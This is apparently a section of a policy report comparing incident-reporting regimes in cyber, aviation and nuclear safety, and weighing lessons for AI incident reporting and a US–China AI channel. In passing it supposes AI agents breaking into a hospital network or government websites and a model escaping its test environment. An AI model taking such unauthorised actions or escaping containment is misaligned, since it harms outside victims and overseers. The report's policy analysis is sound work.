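#### China's one-hour rule

China sets shorter deadlines. Since 1 November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have had one hour to report a relatively serious incident to the authority responsible for their sector and to the police. Government departments have two hours and other network operators have four. A leak of more than a million people's personal data is one example of a relatively serious incident. An operator that does not yet know the cause can send the basic facts first and add the rest later.

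The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, takes reports of cybersecurity incidents through a national hotline, 12387, a website and other routes. A short national number is easy to check and hard to imitate. Operators that took reasonable precautions and reported on time can receive a lighter penalty or none, while those that hide an incident with serious consequences face heavier penalties. There is no independent evidence of how many operators comply.

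### Aviation

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew descended too early, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a voluntary reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were wary of admitting mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA asked NASA to receive the reports. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in 1976, and the FAA still pays for it.

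Anyone who works in aviation, including pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew, can report an incident to NASA by sending in a form. At least two analysts screen it, and they may telephone the reporter to clarify what happened. NASA sends back the part of the form with the reporter's name, date-stamped, so the reporter has proof of filing and NASA keeps no record of their identity. It then removes other identifying details, warns the FAA or the industry about urgent hazards, and puts a selection of the reports in a public database. NASA now receives around 100,000 reports a year.

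The reporter's immunity is limited. The FAA may not use a report in enforcement unless it concerns an accident or a crime, and NASA passes on such reports with the names attached. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, it will waive the penalty only if the violation was unintentional and does not show that the person is unqualified. The person must also have filed a report within ten days and have no violation on record for the previous five years. Even then, the FAA can record the violation.

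#### What compulsory accident reports add

Aircraft operators must notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent investigator, immediately after an accident or certain serious incidents. They must also preserve the wreckage and records. The board can demand evidence but does not regulate airlines, and courts cannot admit its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

These compulsory reports give the board a nearly complete count of accidents. NASA cannot tell from voluntary reports alone whether a rise in complaints about a runway means the runway has become more dangerous or more pilots have decided to write in. Published AI incidents have the same weakness. Anthropic's disclosures in October followed a wide search of its own records, so they may reflect how hard Anthropic looked more than how its models compare with its rivals'.

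Under international aviation rules, the country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the investigation. It must notify the countries that registered, designed and built the aircraft, and each may send a representative. Under a similar rule for AI, Australia would have led an investigation of the Medicare breach, and the United States, where OpenAI developed the model, would have had the right to take part. Australian officials would also have had an established way to ask for evidence held in California.

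Even a mature reporting system can fail to act on what it receives. In January 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The NTSB found that commercial aircraft and helicopters had come close to each other near the airport 15,214 times between October 2021 and December 2024. The FAA had not acted on this pattern, although the data existed.

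### Nuclear safety

The Soviet Union did not announce the Chernobyl accident of 26 April 1986 until 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear power plant detected the fallout. Within five months governments negotiated the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, and about 130 states and organisations have since joined it.

The convention applies when an accident releases radioactive material that has crossed a border, or may do so, and could affect safety in another state. The state where the accident happened must notify those that could be affected "forthwith", directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It must also tell them the time, location and nature of the accident, and later its likely cause and the expected spread of the material. If an affected state asks for more information, it must respond promptly, as far as is reasonably practicable.

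Each party must name an authority and a contact point, and the contact point must always be available. The IAEA runs an emergency centre around the clock, maintains a secure website for official messages, and holds exercises to test whether national contact points answer. No AI channel has anything comparable. A similar test of Services Australia's inbox would have revealed the gaps between its daily checks before OpenAI's email arrived.

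The duty itself has been much harder to enforce. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive material that comes from reprocessing nuclear fuel. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, probably to Russia's Mayak plant. Russia denied the plant was responsible, and no country notified the others of a release. The amounts that reached the rest of Europe were too small to endanger health, so a government could have claimed that the accident fell below the convention's threshold. Companies can similarly argue that an AI incident was not "serious" enough to report.

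The convention has no penalties, and the IAEA cannot enter a site without permission. Governments that do report can also make mistakes. When a Slovenian reactor leaked coolant in 2008, officials in Ljubljana notified Austria and other neighbours on a form meant for exercises. An AI drill should therefore use messages that nobody could confuse with a real report.

### The US–China AI incident channel

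The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents, during President Xi's state visit to Washington. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, which announced "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" and a wider dialogue on risks and benefits. *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), from China's official news agency, Xinhua, describes the same two steps but uses the term AI. Neither account gives a threshold or names an office.

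Later statements added little detail. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the channel as a direct line for the two governments to warn each other about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

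Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* described promises of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. There is no public sign that either government has named a contact point, though they may have exchanged telephone numbers privately.

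#### What the channel needs

Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the US and Chinese governments would each first need a domestic system requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on when to notify each other, and dedicated technical staff would probably have to run the channel. He suggested that an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country would be one likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation, expects a higher threshold, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

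Suppose an American company's AI agent breaks into a Chinese hospital's network during a test. The hospital has one hour to tell the Chinese authorities if it counts as critical infrastructure and the incident is serious enough. No US federal AI law currently requires the developer to tell anyone. The Chinese government might then see an unexplained attack from American computers that the US government knows nothing about. The channel would therefore also need to let the governments ask each other questions, as the nuclear convention does, and commit them to answering quickly.

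The channel must also survive changes of government. American and Chinese officials held a first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, with staff from the National Security Council and the State Department leading the American side. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says this channel did not survive the American political transition, mainly because of how it was staffed. Career officials at a permanent agency would be more likely to stay in their posts, although CAISI's recent history shows that an agency's leadership can also change quickly.

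Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a standing dialogue informed by the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two countries' armed forces have discussed safety at sea since 1998. They argue that regular meetings and a narrow scope help such talks last. The maritime talks have a mixed record. China cancelled them in August 2022 after US House speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

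Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* expresses doubt that the next phase of talks can produce even a crisis-management mechanism like the one Triolo proposes, with agreed red lines. A more modest agreement might still be possible, in which each government names one office that answers at any hour and the two offices exchange a test message every month.

### The channels side by side

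| System | Recipient | Trigger | Deadline | Protection for the reporter | Onward sharing | Contact point | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIRCIA (US) | CISA | Substantial cyber incident; ransom payment | 72 hours; 24 hours | Strong limits on using the report for penalties | Federal agencies within 24 hours | Official portal | None yet, because the rule is not in force |
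| 2015 sharing law (US) | Other companies and government | None; voluntary | None | Shield from lawsuits over sharing | Among companies and agencies | Automated federal system | Weak: 93% fall in volume in two years |
| NIS2 (EU) | National response team or authority | Significant incident | 24 hours, 72 hours, then a month | Reporting alone adds no liability | Affected countries and ENISA | National teams and contact points | Little, because of late adoption |
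| Cyber Resilience Act (EU) | National response team and ENISA | Exploited flaw or severe incident | 24 hours, 72 hours, then a final report | Reporting alone adds no liability | Other national teams, sometimes after a delay | Single platform | Too new |
| China's cyber rule | Sector authority and police, or internet regulator | Relatively serious incident | One to four hours | Possible leniency | Higher authorities | 12387 hotline | No independent evidence |
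| NASA's aviation system (US) | NASA | Any safety concern; voluntary | Ten days to qualify for a waiver | Anonymity and limited immunity | FAA, industry and public, without names | Official form; dated receipt | Around 100,000 reports a year |
| Accident reporting (US) | NTSB | Accident or listed serious incident | Immediate | Limits on use of the board's reports in court | FAA, manufacturers and foreign investigators | Round-the-clock centre | Nearly complete count of accidents |
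| Nuclear convention | Affected states and the IAEA | Release that may affect safety abroad | "Forthwith" | None | Other states, through the IAEA | Always available, with regular tests | Mixed: contact points work better than the duty |
| EU AI Office | AI Office | Serious incident with a systemic-risk model | "Without undue delay" | Reporting is not an admission | National authorities, as appropriate | EU SEND | Mixed: outsiders revealed some cases |
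| California's SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | Exemption from public-records requests | Governor, legislature and other agencies | State portal | No figures before 2027 |
| US–China AI channel | The other government; no office named | "Serious" incident; no public definition | None announced | None announced | Unknown | None announced | None yet |

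AI channels look weakest on testing their contact points and protecting reporters. They are closer to the other fields on deadlines. California's 24-hour deadline matches the first deadline in the EU's cyber laws, but California's applies only when someone is in imminent danger.

### Does separating the receiver from the enforcer increase reporting?

The early history of NASA's aviation reporting system is the best-known evidence that separating the recipient of reports from the regulator works. Pilots distrusted the FAA's earlier program even though it offered some immunity, and the system grew after NASA, a neutral agency, took over. But NASA also removed names from reports, which the FAA could have done through a separate office of its own, so this history doesn't show how much of the growth came from changing the recipient.

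Denmark gives a better test of that alternative. In 2001 it passed a law that made it an offence not to report aviation incidents, kept reports confidential and protected reporters from punishment. Reports from Danish air traffic controllers rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year, even though they went to a unit inside the authority that regulated the industry. A strong legal promise can therefore achieve much of what separating the report recipient from the regulator does.

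Since the 1990s, many US airlines have run programmes in which a committee reviews employees' safety reports. The committee includes an FAA inspector, an airline representative and usually a union representative. The FAA generally agrees not to punish honest mistakes that it learns about only through a report. Employees use these programmes heavily even though the regulator helps review their reports.

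Fear of an enforcer can still lead people to hide serious failures. In 2016, while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating an earlier breach at Uber, hackers stole data about millions of the company's customers and drivers. Uber's security chief, Joe Sullivan, hid the new breach from the commission and arranged to pay the hackers $100,000, which the company presented as a reward for finding a flaw. A jury convicted him of obstruction in 2022. He might have reported the breach sooner to a neutral recipient, but without an enforcer he would have faced no consequences for hiding it.

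The argument for separating the recipient of reports from the enforcer depends on the share of incidents that companies report and the share of reports that lead to a remedy. Suppose 100 near misses occur in a year. A neutral recipient receives reports of 80 and gets half of them fixed, for a total of 40. An enforcer receives reports of only 40 but gets 90% of them fixed, for a total of 36. In general, separation leads to more fixes only if it raises reporting by a larger factor than it lowers the chance of a remedy.

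A neutral recipient, separate from the regulator, is likely to work well for near misses. Other developers usually want to avoid the same failure, so a warning may be enough, and nobody outside the company is likely to discover the event unless the company reports it. A neutral recipient is less suitable for serious incidents, because it cannot order a developer to stop a model, preserve logs or compensate a victim. Encouraging companies to report also matters less in these cases, because the victim or the press may reveal the incident anyway.

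Aviation divides its reports similarly. Pilots report their mistakes to NASA, but the immunity they get for doing so does not cover accidents, which operators must report to the NTSB. The nuclear convention shows the danger of leaving serious events to a recipient without power. The IAEA could do little when no country admitted to the ruthenium release.

CIRCIA combines the two approaches. It gives CISA the power to demand information but limits what the government may do with a voluntary answer. An AI law could do the same by sending near misses to a neutral body and serious incidents to a recipient with subpoena power. It should state which incidents lose protection, as the aviation rules do. A company that hid a known danger or deliberately let an agent loose should not escape a penalty by reporting it.

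### What transfers to AI

Anonymity protects AI developers less than it protects pilots, because a pilot who reports a mistake is one of hundreds of thousands, whereas rivals could often guess which AI developer had written a report. Limits on how a report can be used are therefore more valuable to an AI company than anonymity.

Anonymity might work better for individual employees, since the largest developers have thousands of staff. An engineer could tell a neutral body that a model had escaped its test environment and that managers had decided not to report it. But if few people had access to the logs, the company might identify the engineer by checking who had opened them. To protect the engineer, the body would have to describe the event vaguely when it questioned the company, or ask about several incidents at once.

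NASA's system protects individuals from losing their licences, whereas AI laws mainly address companies. A company worries about lawsuits, customers, its share price and export restrictions, and a promise from one regulator covers only some of these. CIRCIA's bar on using reports as evidence would help with lawsuits, but nothing in the older systems would protect a company from losing customers who read about an incident in the news.

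Commercial secrecy is also a greater problem for AI than for aviation. Airlines can report a near miss on a runway without revealing much about their business, and a crash damages public trust in all of them. An AI agent's transcript may reveal training methods that rivals would like to copy, so it would be hard to publish a full factual record as the NTSB does. The recipient could instead publish the sequence of events and the lesson, and have an independent expert confirm that the withheld details support that lesson.

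The most important difference is that AI developers often harm people outside their own industry. A pilot who ignores a hazard may die in a crash, and a hacked company has its own reasons to call for help. When an AI agent breaks into a government website, the developer's staff are safe and the victim may never notice. Voluntary reporting is therefore likely to be weaker for AI than for aviation, and the case for a legal duty to report is stronger.

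Victims' reports can provide an independent check, as Swedish detectors did after Chernobyl. When a hospital reports an unexplained break-in to CISA or to an EU response team, the recipient could compare the time, internet addresses and method with reports from AI developers. If they matched, the hospital would learn what had happened. If the break-in looked like the work of an AI agent but matched no developer's report, officials would have a reason to ask the leading companies to search their logs.

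To compare reports, cyber and AI recipients need legal permission to see each other's reports and a few common fields on their forms. CISA already asks detailed questions about how an attacker got in. It could also ask whether the victim suspects an AI agent, and AI laws could require developers to list the internet addresses their agents used. These small additions to existing forms would make it harder for a developer to decide alone whether anyone learns of an incident.
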